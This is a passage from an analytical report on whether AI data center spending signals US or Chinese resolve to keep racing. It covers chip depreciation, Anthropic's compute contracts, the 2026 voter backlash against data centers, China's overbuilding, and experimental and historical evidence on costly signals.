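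The critics have a better case on obsolescence, which lowers the rent a chip can earn. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but by October 2025 one cost $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract. The price then rose to $2.35 by March 2026 as capacity sold out. The older A100, which Amazon launched at $4.10 an hour in 2020, now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58. It costs only about 40 cents an hour to run, so its owner still has good reason to keep it on.

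So a chip can work for eight years but earn most of its money early. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, would bring in about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two. He projects the later years' income from current rents. He recommends a depreciation schedule that charges more in the early years. Applied to the campus, it would leave $17.6 billion at stake after three years, roughly midway between the two columns of the table.

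The industry as a whole seems to be earning enough to cover its depreciation. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports an estimate by Azeem Azhar that companies outside China took in $25 billion from AI computing in the first quarter of 2026 and recorded $21 billion in depreciation. The remaining $4 billion had to cover power, staff and interest, so the margin was thin, and assuming a shorter life for the machines would have erased it.

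On Zeoli's schedule, which fits the rental record best, half the outlay is gone in a little under three years. For about three years after it opens, a campus is therefore reasonably good evidence of what its owner was willing to spend. After that, a rival would learn more from whether the owner replaces the chips. Keeping the same campus equipped would cost $4.3 billion a year if chips last six years and $8.7 billion if they last three, so the campus is mostly an installment cost in Quek's terms. Earlier industrial buildouts held their value much longer. Steel mills and rail tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years, according to an analysis by Brightman quoted by Fortune (2026).

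### Moving chips from research to customers

Once a campus is finished, its owner has a strong incentive to keep it running. Bernstein puts the electricity bill for a gigawatt at about $1.3 billion a year, a small sum next to the $26 billion already spent on equipment. But the owner can keep the campus running just by serving existing models.

Companies already move chips to different jobs as the chips age. SiliconANGLE describes a typical sequence in which a chip first trains models, then serves live users, and finally does non-urgent batch work. A slowdown would move chips from training to serving users sooner. Whether this would be cheap depends on how much computing now goes into research and how quickly customers could use the capacity that was freed.

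Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public gives some evidence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. These figures are hard to reconcile with the $8.9 billion total for all computing and infrastructure given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The $9.7 billion may include other costs. If the total is right and serving customers cost $2.4 billion, research cost about $6.5 billion, or nearly three quarters of the total.

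An AI company that slowed its research could not easily switch all the freed capacity to serving customers. Anthropic would have needed almost four times as much customer use to fill all its capacity. Its cost of serving customers grew 135 percent in a year, however, and at that rate customers would fill the existing capacity in about a year and a half if Anthropic added no more. This might take longer if customers were waiting for better models. But customers would not have to fill all of the capacity, because some research would continue during a slowdown, such as safety testing and work to make existing models cheaper to run.

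If many laboratories moved chips to serving customers at once, rents would fall. An H100 rented at $2.35 an hour earns its owner $1.95 an hour after running costs. If rents halved, the owner would earn about 60 percent less but would still keep the chip on. Rents would have to fall by 83 percent before switching it off made sense. The owner could lose a lot of money before rents fell that far, but the chip would still be serving paying customers.

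Some parts of a campus would be less useful for serving customers. The largest training runs need faster connections between chips than serving users generally does. But Bernstein estimates that all networking makes up about 13 percent of the cost, or $4.6 billion per gigawatt, so the loss would be limited even if the networking became worthless.

Slowing down would mainly leave companies with unused capacity that they had built or ordered for growth that no longer comes. A company with one finished campus full of paying users would lose little by giving up frontier training. The loss could be much larger for a company still building several campuses sized for future models, largely because it has promised to pay for capacity it doesn't have yet.

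### Contracts that remain after the decision

Anthropic has signed take-or-pay contracts with three cloud companies, so it owes each a minimum amount even if it uses nothing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, payable as the suppliers deliver the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the contracts run until 2033 or 2036, and that Anthropic can end them only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

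A take-or-pay contract removes the saving from slowing down but adds no penalty, because the company owes the same payment either way. Suppose a company rents computing power for 10 a year, and could use it to earn 9 from frontier work or 8 from serving existing models. Without a contract it would stop renting, because both uses lose money. With a take-or-pay contract it owes the 10 regardless, so it continues frontier work and loses 1, instead of the 2 it would lose by serving existing models. The contract keeps the company racing, but a small change in the value of either use would be enough to make it switch.

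Other agreements are easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. But from early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. An observer who added up the headline amounts would count the whole $120.5 billion as a commitment, although Anthropic could avoid paying most of it.

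| Agreement | Amount | If the customer slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion | It still owes the money |
| Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | It can cancel from early 2027 |
| Further financing for Anthropic from Google and Amazon | Up to $35 billion | It may lose access to the money |
| Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus | Up to $105 billion | Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent |

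The financing comes closest to penalizing a slowdown. Google offered Anthropic up to $20 billion more, subject partly to revenue targets, although the amount falls if Google buys shares in the public offering. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, released in stages as Anthropic reaches computing capacity targets. A company that stopped expanding could miss those targets just when it needed cash to make its minimum payments. But Anthropic could meet the targets by serving more customers with the models it already has.

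Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totaled $900.9 billion in November 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due within a year of September 30, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, so the first year's payments slightly exceed a year of revenue at that rate, even before salaries. To make them, Anthropic needs either revenue growth or new money from investors.

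Power contracts can also require minimum payments, but the sums are smaller. Even if the owner of a one-gigawatt campus had to buy all of its electricity at Bernstein's price, it would owe about $1.3 billion a year, less than a third of the annual cost of replacing its chips every six years.

Debt makes more firms depend on the same forecasts. Zeoli reports that lenders who accept chips as security expect repayment within three to five years, before a customer's contract ends. They rely on that customer to keep paying. If the customer fails, the lenders have a claim on chips that many other owners may be selling at the same time.

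Suppliers also have money at stake. Google and Amazon sell Anthropic computing power, own shares in it and offer it financing, so if Anthropic got into trouble they would lose both a customer and part of their investment. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that, for the Ohio campus, Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing $250 billion of OpenAI's obligations and financing another $350 billion of chips. The deal Nvidia signed three weeks later covers the value of the data centers instead of OpenAI's rent.

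Nvidia covers only what SB Energy, the owner, can't recover from a new tenant or a sale. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays. OpenAI therefore can't leave at Nvidia's expense, although Nvidia would bear the loss if OpenAI couldn't repay it.

These arrangements make it costly for companies to shrink, but they don't bind the American government, which signed none of them. The government would suffer only indirectly, if the companies' losses spread through lenders and suppliers.

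### Counting the growth that investors expect

Some analysts would object that equipment and contracts are the smaller part of the cost, because share prices and economic growth depend on what people expect AI to earn later. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the American economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without investment in information-processing equipment and software. The Economist warned that big technology companies could lose $2 trillion to $4 trillion in market value if their servers lasted only one or two years, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*. The higher estimate is about three times the four largest buyers' capital spending for 2024 to 2026, which totals about $1.3 trillion by Zeoli's figures.

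The objection is right that the loss could be far larger than the resale arithmetic suggests, but neither figure measures the cost of slowing frontier development. The growth figure is calculated by removing an entire category of investment without replacing it, while companies could keep building data centers for their existing customers during a slowdown. The Economist's scenario concerns equipment that becomes obsolete faster than expected. If all the leading companies slowed down, their models might become obsolete more slowly, since models lose customers mainly to newer ones, as Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter.

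A company that slowed down alone would still owe its minimum payments, while its competitors would release better models and its customers could leave at short notice. Large investments are therefore better evidence that a company won't stop by itself than that it would reject a limit applying to everyone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, even though Anthropic had hundreds of billions of dollars in obligations. He has said that Anthropic plans for demand near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it could still pay its bills in a bad year. If that is true, the company could survive considerably less growth than its investors hope for.

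*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt campus would lose more than $5 billion. Leaving a finished campus idle for a year could cost more, since its equipment would age. On the two schedules above, the campus loses $4.9 billion or $9.3 billion of its value in the first year, and the owner would also give up any profit. A slowdown that let the campus serve customers would avoid much of this loss.

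If investors lost confidence, the companies that depend on their money would have to cut back even if the government wanted to keep racing. *The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) argues that the United States could cut back faster than China after a market correction, because Chinese state banks and funds can keep refinancing projects that lose money. A rival that expected such a correction would have reason to wait for it, no matter how much American companies had already spent.

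## Domestic politics for and against building

A promise to stay ahead in AI binds a president only if someone at home would punish a retreat. Fearon called this punishment an audience cost in 1994. In his account, a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down embarrasses the country, and voters can replace that leader. A rival who knows this has more reason to believe the threat.

Voters are only one possible audience. Investors can sell shares when a company cuts back, and party superiors can end the career of an official who disappoints them. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats face audience costs too, if members of the ruling elite can remove them. Any audience has to notice a slowdown, object to it and have some means of punishing it. The events of 2026 make it doubtful that American voters would object.

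### What would make an American slowdown painful

The strongest pressure to keep building is economic. Asia Times reported that data center spending added more to American growth in 2025 than all consumer spending did, and AI investment came to nearly 2 percent of national output. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya has warned that opposition to data centers could take 2 to 3 percentage points off annual growth. That estimate is probably too high, since the American economy grows by about that much in a normal year, but any president would worry about a much smaller loss.

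The stock market plummeted after the November elections as voters turned against data centers, according to a video that accompanies CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But investors feared that fewer data centers would be built, and a limit on training new models might cost them less.

In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to approve large data centers faster and to open suitable federal land to them, and the Department of Energy soon offered four of its own sites. But a later president can easily withdraw the order, and most data centers are on private land, where towns control zoning and states regulate utilities.

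In November 2025, Washington had an opportunity to take on a financial penalty for slowing AI development. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help the company finance its chips. If the government had guaranteed OpenAI's chip debt, taxpayers would have lost money had the company cut back far enough to default, and a president considering a slowdown would have had to weigh that loss. Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, and Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

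Sacks added that the country had at least five major frontier companies, and that others would replace any that failed. Someone determined to race could easily hold that view. But the government had declined to risk public money on a particular builder, and nine months later Nvidia, rather than the government, guaranteed the Ohio campus. If a large AI company failed and endangered its lenders, the government might still rescue it to protect the economy.

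The industry also tried to deter politicians from opposing it. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions on the 2026 races with little success, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

### The backlash of 2026

Public opinion turned against data centers within a year. In August 2025, the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on having a data center built near them. By May 2026, 21 percent were in favor and 71 percent against, according to *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley 2026). In a University of Pennsylvania poll cited by Parekh, opposition rose from 49 percent in March to more than 60 percent by August.

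Politicians in both parties have moved to restrict data centers. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, imposed a one-year moratorium on the largest ones. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, hosted Trump at a data center summit in 2025 but signed an order a year later that lets the state block data centers. Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican running for governor of Ohio, pledged to pause approvals.

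The sharpest reversal was in Texas, home of Stargate's only operating site. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". In June 2026 he told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). On August 3 he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection, and no project could move forward until regulators had finished the audit (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The state's grid operator, ERCOT, then postponed a review step due that week (Greenberg Traurig, *Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects*). On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data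 centers (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 projects that wanted large amounts of power, not all of them data centers. Some accounts treat this figure as the number of data centers Abbott halted. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reports that the tracked projects had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Few of them could have been built soon in any case. The Texas Tribune counted 335 data centers in operation and at least 248 planned, with hundreds more at earlier stages.

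Trump called it a mistake for Texas to turn away an industry that could be bigger than oil. But the halt was not absolute. Sixteen days after Abbott lost his election, Texas approved the gas plant for OpenAI's site in Shackelford County.

### Counting the votes of November 3

Voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026. Outlets report different totals, but in every published count the side wanting restrictions won all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects, though the question did not mention data centers.

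The two original lists come from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, and the polling firm Redbud. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) and *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) use Ballotpedia's list. Lundry (2026), who created Redbud's list, describes it in *Data Center Doldrums*, and *When China laughs at the US’ AI boom* (Yew, 2026) uses it.

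| Reported result | Original source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 41 | Ballotpedia | Measures on November 3 |
| 44 of 45 | Redbud | Measures on November 3 with complete counts |
| 46 of 47 | Redbud | All the measures it tracked on November 3 |
| 50 measures in 13 states | Ballotpedia | The whole year, including six earlier votes and three due in December |

Both lists include 21 measures in Ohio, so the difference must come from other states. Redbud Consulting counted seven votes on pauses in Maine and advisory votes in five Illinois townships. Montminy names four Maine towns and four Illinois townships, which probably accounts for most of the gap. Redbud's own two figures seem to differ because of timing. Its *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) treats a California result as complete only when the county calls its count final, and the city of Alhambra was still counting ballots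 on November 8.

In the typical measure, 77 percent of voters chose restriction. But the 47 measures together drew only about 260,000 voters, who were not a cross-section of the country. Residents had put 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September on the ballot, so the votes took place largely where opponents were already organized. No state held a statewide vote. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts but failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed.

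National exit polls are better evidence of how widespread the opposition was. NBC News and CBS News each found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community. In the CBS poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans were opposed.

The number of votes for Congress that the issue changed is much harder to estimate. In NBC's poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but about 90 percent said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. An OpenAI-funded survey by TrueDot.ai found that only 3 percent considered data centers their most important issue. TrueDot also asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes. Lundry concludes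 that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of that issue people could see and vote against.

The climate group Climate Power, which has a stake in the result, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). CBS News found that most data center opponents voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway.

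The people who will now decide on permits are less friendly to data center construction. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to Miller's *Balance of power latest* (2026). They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after campaigning against data centers, PBS News reports in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, wants a moratorium until the state passes new laws on issues such as water and electricity. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45 percent of planned US capacity is in states likely to restrict data centers.

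Congress is less likely to stop the buildout while Trump is president. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reports an early Associated Press count of 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats for Democrats, far short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto.

### When voters reward stopping

In Fearon's model, leaders lose support when they back down. A leader whose voters dislike data centers may gain support by backing down, which reverses the sign of the audience cost. In the worked example, state A expects a payoff of −5 from racing if its resolve is low and 30 if its resolve is high. The table adds how A's voters respond if it slows down.

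| Voters' reaction to slowing down | A's payoff from slowing down | A with low resolve | A with high resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish A by 10 | −10 | Races | Races |
| Don't react | 0 | Slows down | Races |
| Reward A with 10 | 10 | Slows down | Races |
| Reward A with 35 | 35 | Slows down | Slows down |

In the first case rival B yields, because A will race whatever its type. In the last case B always contests the lead, because even a highly resolved A would rather slow down and have its voters' approval. A reward of 10 for slowing down also removes the commitment that building created earlier, when a finished data center made racing worth 5 to a low-resolve A and slowing down was worth 0. With the reward, a low-resolve A prefers to slow down even after it has built.

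American voters have shown they will reward politicians for stopping construction, but that is a different policy from slowing frontier development. When TrueDot asked what worried people most about data centers, 23 percent named higher electricity bills and 15 percent named harm from AI. A company that paid for its own power might win over some of the first group without training fewer models. Opposition also weakens with distance. A Stockton University poll found that 65 percent of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in their own town, but voters were evenly split, at 40 percent each, on data centers nationally. A president could therefore keep building in remote places with less political backlash.

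Some evidence suggests that voters would accept a slowdown at the frontier too. Stanciuc notes that earlier polls in Iowa and Ohio found that voters put AI safety ahead of the AI race. Those voters would be unlikely to punish a president for an agreement with China that made AI safer, and a tied-hands signal depends on the threat of such punishment.

### Whether defying voters shows more resolve

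One could object that if building is unpopular, a government that builds anyway loses political support as well as spending money, and revenue from customers can't make up for the lost support. This objection is serious because the lost support could make building a net loss even when expected profits cover the spending. If a data center in the worked example broke even commercially but A's leader lost support worth 35, only a high-resolve A would build it.

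The price has to fall on whoever's resolve the rival is trying to judge, however. In 2026 it fell mostly on other people.

| Official | Position on data centers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor and two commissioners of Piqua, Ohio | Backed a Meta data center of up to 1.4 GW | Voters recalled all three |
| Senator Jon Husted of Ohio | His opponent's ads called him "the face of data centers" | Lost by about five points |
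| Governor Greg Abbott of Texas | Promoted data centers, then halted approvals | Lost |
| President Trump | Defended data centers throughout | Wasn't on the ballot, but his party lost Congress |

Mayors and senators do not decide whether the United States slows down at the frontier. Trump has more say in that. Although the Constitution bars him from a third term, losing Congress still hurt him, and he kept defending data centers despite unfavorable polls and calls to stop from his own party's candidates. A rival could reasonably take this as some evidence of his personal resolve. It would be stronger evidence if he thought data centers were a burden, but he describes them as an industry that could outgrow oil.

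Most of the officials who did have to face voters gave way. Abbott reversed himself within a year, and Michigan's Republican Senate candidate supported a pause. The next president will want to win a second term, so a rival trying to predict how that president will act would learn more from these officials than from Trump.

Another problem with the objection is that voters who punish a leader for building may reward the same leader for stopping. Suppose A's leader loses 35 in support by building but would win back 35 by slowing down later. If B challenged a high-resolve A, A would then get 35 from slowing down and only 30 from racing, so B should challenge A even after it builds. Defying voters therefore signals resolve only if they punish building heavily and would give little credit for a slowdown. That combination is possible, since people who object to a data center near their homes may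 not care what its chips are doing, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Construction and careers in China

Chinese officials have no comparable voters to fear, and Chinese AI companies have met little of the resistance that American ones face, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026). If the objection above is right, construction in China is a weaker signal, because leaders there take little political risk by building.

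Local officials in China answer to superiors in the party, who have long rewarded growth and large, visible projects with promotion. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Beijing made data centers a priority, and by 2024 more than 500 projects were under way, Asia Times reports. The projects also offered a way to replace some of the growth that China was losing as its property market slumped. A mayor could therefore have good reasons to build a data center without having any view on how long China should race the United States.

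By 2025, as much as 80 percent of China's new computing capacity stood idle, according to Chinese business media. That is an upper estimate, but it fits the low rates of use that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found. One reason was that local governments had built data centers for training models, often in the remote west, just as demand shifted toward serving users in eastern cities, which requires faster responses and different hardware. American export controls also made good chips scarce. An observer counting new data centers in 2024 would have seen a huge national effort, but much of it was a mistake that Beijing later tried to correct.

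On a visit to France in 2024, Xi denied that China had an overcapacity problem, but he later began to criticize the overbuilding in public. In July 2025 he asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He has also attacked *neijuan*, or "involution", wasteful competition in which everyone invests more and nobody gets ahead.

The central government has since tried to coordinate construction instead of only encouraging it. In July 2025 Reuters reported plans for a national network to pool and sell surplus computing power. The later restrictions on small local data centers, and the draft plan to have state telecom companies run a national system, are also attempts at coordination. If these measures work, new construction will be better evidence of what Beijing wants than the boom of 2023 and 2024 was. But the number of projects could also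 fall, and a rival might mistake the elimination of wasteful projects for a loss of resolve.

None of this constrains Xi himself. The central leadership can punish a local official for building too much or too little, but it is hard to see who in the party would punish Xi for agreeing to slow down. He could even present an agreement as part of the campaign against wasteful investment.

Investors are a weaker audience in China as well. Chinese AI shares fell in October 2026, raising concerns about valuations and profits, but analysts thought the downturn did not necessarily threaten China's broader AI ambitions, according to CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026). Such a fall hurts private companies that need to sell shares most, but state-funded projects can continue, so a rival can learn little from share prices about how long Beijing is willing to keep paying.

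### Claims that China stirred up the American backlash

Some Americans believe that China is partly behind the domestic opposition to data centers. If so, the elections would be weaker evidence of what American voters want, and Beijing would have an easy way to slow its rival. China has a motive, because, as Yew points out, a long slowdown in American construction would give it more room to catch up. There is also a precedent. In 2022 the security company Mandiant described a network of fake pro-China accounts, some posing as worried Texans, that campaigned against a planned rare-earth processing plant.

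Masley reviewed the main reports of Chinese involvement, including those by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, the American Energy Institute and OpenAI. The reports contain some real evidence. Small organizations based in China have run fake accounts that post about data centers, and Chinese state media have covered the American buildout negatively. A billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party has funded American activist groups such as CodePink, and groups in that circle have recently paid more attention to data centers.

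There is much less evidence that any of this changed many minds. Masley describes the fake accounts as ineffective and thinks the people running them were probably not acting on Beijing's orders. The activist groups are small, and in the one or two places where they helped to block a project, many angry residents were already fighting it. Masley supports markets and economic growth, so has no obvious reason to make the opposition look better than it is. OpenAI builds data centers and would benefit if people saw opponents of these projects as foreign dupes.

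The pattern of opposition also fits domestic causes better. Most Republicans are opposed, though few of them are likely to follow CodePink, and the most common worry is electricity bills. In a Consumer Reports survey, about 80 percent of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their bill had gone up. Masley was writing in August 2026, before the elections, and a covert campaign could have escaped notice, but only a very large one could explain a shift from an even split to 71 percent opposed in nine months.

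## What experiments and earlier rivalries show

The signaling models assume that a rival considers what an expensive action would have cost a less resolved state. Researchers have used experiments to test whether people reason this way, and historical records to test whether costlier signals get better results. None of these studies involved data centers, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

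### Four mechanisms at three prices

In December 2017, Quek tested his four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read that Country X had a territorial dispute with Country Z and had threatened war unless Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and one cost level (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"). In the reducible version, X would recover the full cost if it carried out its threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

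| Mechanism | X pays 0 | X pays 2 | X pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Paying the high price rather than nothing made the threat more credible by 0.85 points for sunk costs, 0.46 for tied hands and 1.84 for reducible costs. The gain of 0.35 for installments could be due to chance. The low price increased credibility only for reducible costs. Participants knew that X could have paid up to 10, so they may have seen a payment of 2 as half-hearted.

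Most of the cost of a data center buildout is paid in installments, which were the least effective signal of resolve in Quek's experiment. Reducible costs were the most effective, but the signaling country in the experiment lost its whole payment if it didn't follow through, whereas a company that slowed down could still use its chips.

The differences between mechanisms are less certain than they look in the table. In the first column X paid nothing under any mechanism, so the four ratings should have been about the same, yet they range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the scenario alone therefore changed the ratings more than the high price did for three of the four mechanisms, which makes comparisons within a row more reliable than comparisons between rows.

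The participants also had an advantage that a real rival lacks, because Quek told them what the signal cost X.

### Whether receivers follow the reasoning

In experiments that Quek published in 2016, people played the sunk-cost game online and in a laboratory at MIT, with rewards that depended on their choices. The signal cost 2 on the same scale, which in theory only a highly resolved sender would pay. Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. But receivers backed down about as often whether or not the sender had paid. A threat that cost nothing deterred 51 percent of them online and 56 percent in the laboratory.

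Perhaps the receivers didn't put themselves in the sender's place. Or perhaps they noticed the payment but thought it was small, which would fit the low ratings for a price of 2 in the later experiments. In that case, they judged the signal by its size when they should have asked who would be willing to pay for it. People who make this mistake would be too impressed by data centers, which involve enormous sums but may have a net cost close to nothing.

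Receivers seem to understand tied hands better. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader in a dispute over an American military base. The leader either threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, or made no threat. The share of participants who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Before participants learned that nothing had happened, the threat also made them more likely to expect an attack, by 22 points if the country was a democracy and 24 if it was a dictatorship.

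The difference between the two kinds of government was not statistically significant. Foreigners might therefore assume that Xi would suffer at home for abandoning a public pledge, even though it is hard to see who in China would punish him. That assumption can deter a rival as well as a real penalty can. However, the threat in the experiment was specific, so everyone could tell when the leader had backed down. A promise to lead in AI is too vague for there to be a clear moment when a leader breaks it.

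Leaders decide how to respond to another country's buildout, so it matters whether they react to such signals as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran an experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Politicians and the public both saw a country as more resolved when it sank costs or tied its hands. But how much weight politicians gave these signals depended partly on their attitudes to using military force. The same buildout could therefore persuade one Chinese or American leader but not another.

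Military officers may be harder to convince. In *Cheap fights, credible threats*, Zegart (2018) surveyed 259 foreign officers and found that they considered costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed.

Observers' judgments of a country's resolve are also related to how they already feel about it. In *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13,051 people in eleven countries in Asia and the Pacific in 2022. They described a crisis between China and the respondent's own country, then asked how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down. People who thought China was powerful expected it to show more resolve, as deterrence theory predicts, but disliking China predicted high estimates of its resolve about as strongly. These are correlations, and some people may dislike China because they think it is resolved.

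Hostile governments may each start out believing that the other will not slow down. In the worked example, a rival that was already 90 percent sure of A's resolve would yield without any signal, so A would gain nothing by spending more. A real rival might not yield, though. Chubb and colleagues suggest that an image of resolve could harden opposition to compromise, because the people most likely to see a country as resolved are those who already dislike it.

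### Bases, bombers and warships

Historical records show how governments behaved when the stakes were real, but they rarely allow the effect of a signal's cost to be separated from the effects of its other features. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, identified all 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons to another country between 1945 and 2000. Countries that hosted the weapons were attacked about as often as countries that didn't, while countries with a nuclear-armed ally were attacked less often than those without one.

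Stationing weapons abroad is close to a sunk-cost signal, since the United States could usually have hit the same targets from farther away. An alliance treaty ties a government's hands. Comparing the two therefore seems to favor tying hands, and Fuhrmann and Sechser conclude that words can be as good as deeds.

However, attackers could have been responding to the ally's nuclear arsenal rather than to the penalty for breaking a treaty. They could also have been responding to the ally's own interest in fighting, since governments tend to make alliances with countries they would want to defend anyway. The superpowers may also have sent nuclear weapons to the allies in most danger, such as West Germany, which would make any protection the weapons gave harder to detect.

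Abigail Post ran into similar difficulties in studying compellence, the use of threats to make another state change what it is doing. *Strength in Signals* (Post 2014), a master's thesis, found that land, naval and air demonstrations worked equally well. Larger sunk costs made no difference, but targets complied more often if the demonstration also tied the sender's hands. *Flying to Fail* (Post 2019), which used 210 cases, found that success was less likely with air signals than with the alternatives. Moving aircraft costs less money, puts fewer lives at risk, does the sender less political harm and changes the balance of forces less. Because these differences occur together, the weak results for air power can't show which one matters.

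In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser confirm that mobilizing forces makes threats more effective. They conclude that this is probably because mobilization shifts the local military balance, so the target expects to do worse in a fight, and not because of its political effects. If the same is true of AI, a buildout would influence a rival mainly through what the chips can do, and it would matter little whether the spending had been a sacrifice.

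In her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that the United States had made war too cheap for its threats to show resolve, by relying on volunteers, drones and borrowed money. By her count, American threats succeeded in 55 percent of eleven Cold War cases but only 25 percent of eight later ones. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes. For example, he attributes Syria's withdrawal of its tanks from Jordan in 1970 to mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance, not to American ships. Reclassifying the three cases lowers the Cold War figure to 27 percent.

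Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt that a country would use force if it could do so at little loss to itself. Zegart similarly argues that drone threats can be convincing because a country can keep using drones for a long time. Likewise, even if a profitable data center buildout reveals little about resolve, a rival has good reason to expect it to continue as long as it stays profitable.

Timing can also make expensive signals look ineffective. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* reports that beyond a certain point, costlier signals are associated with less capitulation. Before the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, the most expensive military moves came late, when threats were already likely to fail and troops were deployed partly to prepare for war. The same pattern may appear with very large AI buildouts. If governments and companies spend the most once they have decided to race, heavy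 spending will coincide with rivals' refusal to yield, even if the spending didn't cause it.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, such as a diplomatic note or a change in alert level. A dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is behavior that observers believe is hard to fake because it is tied to what a state really wants or can do.

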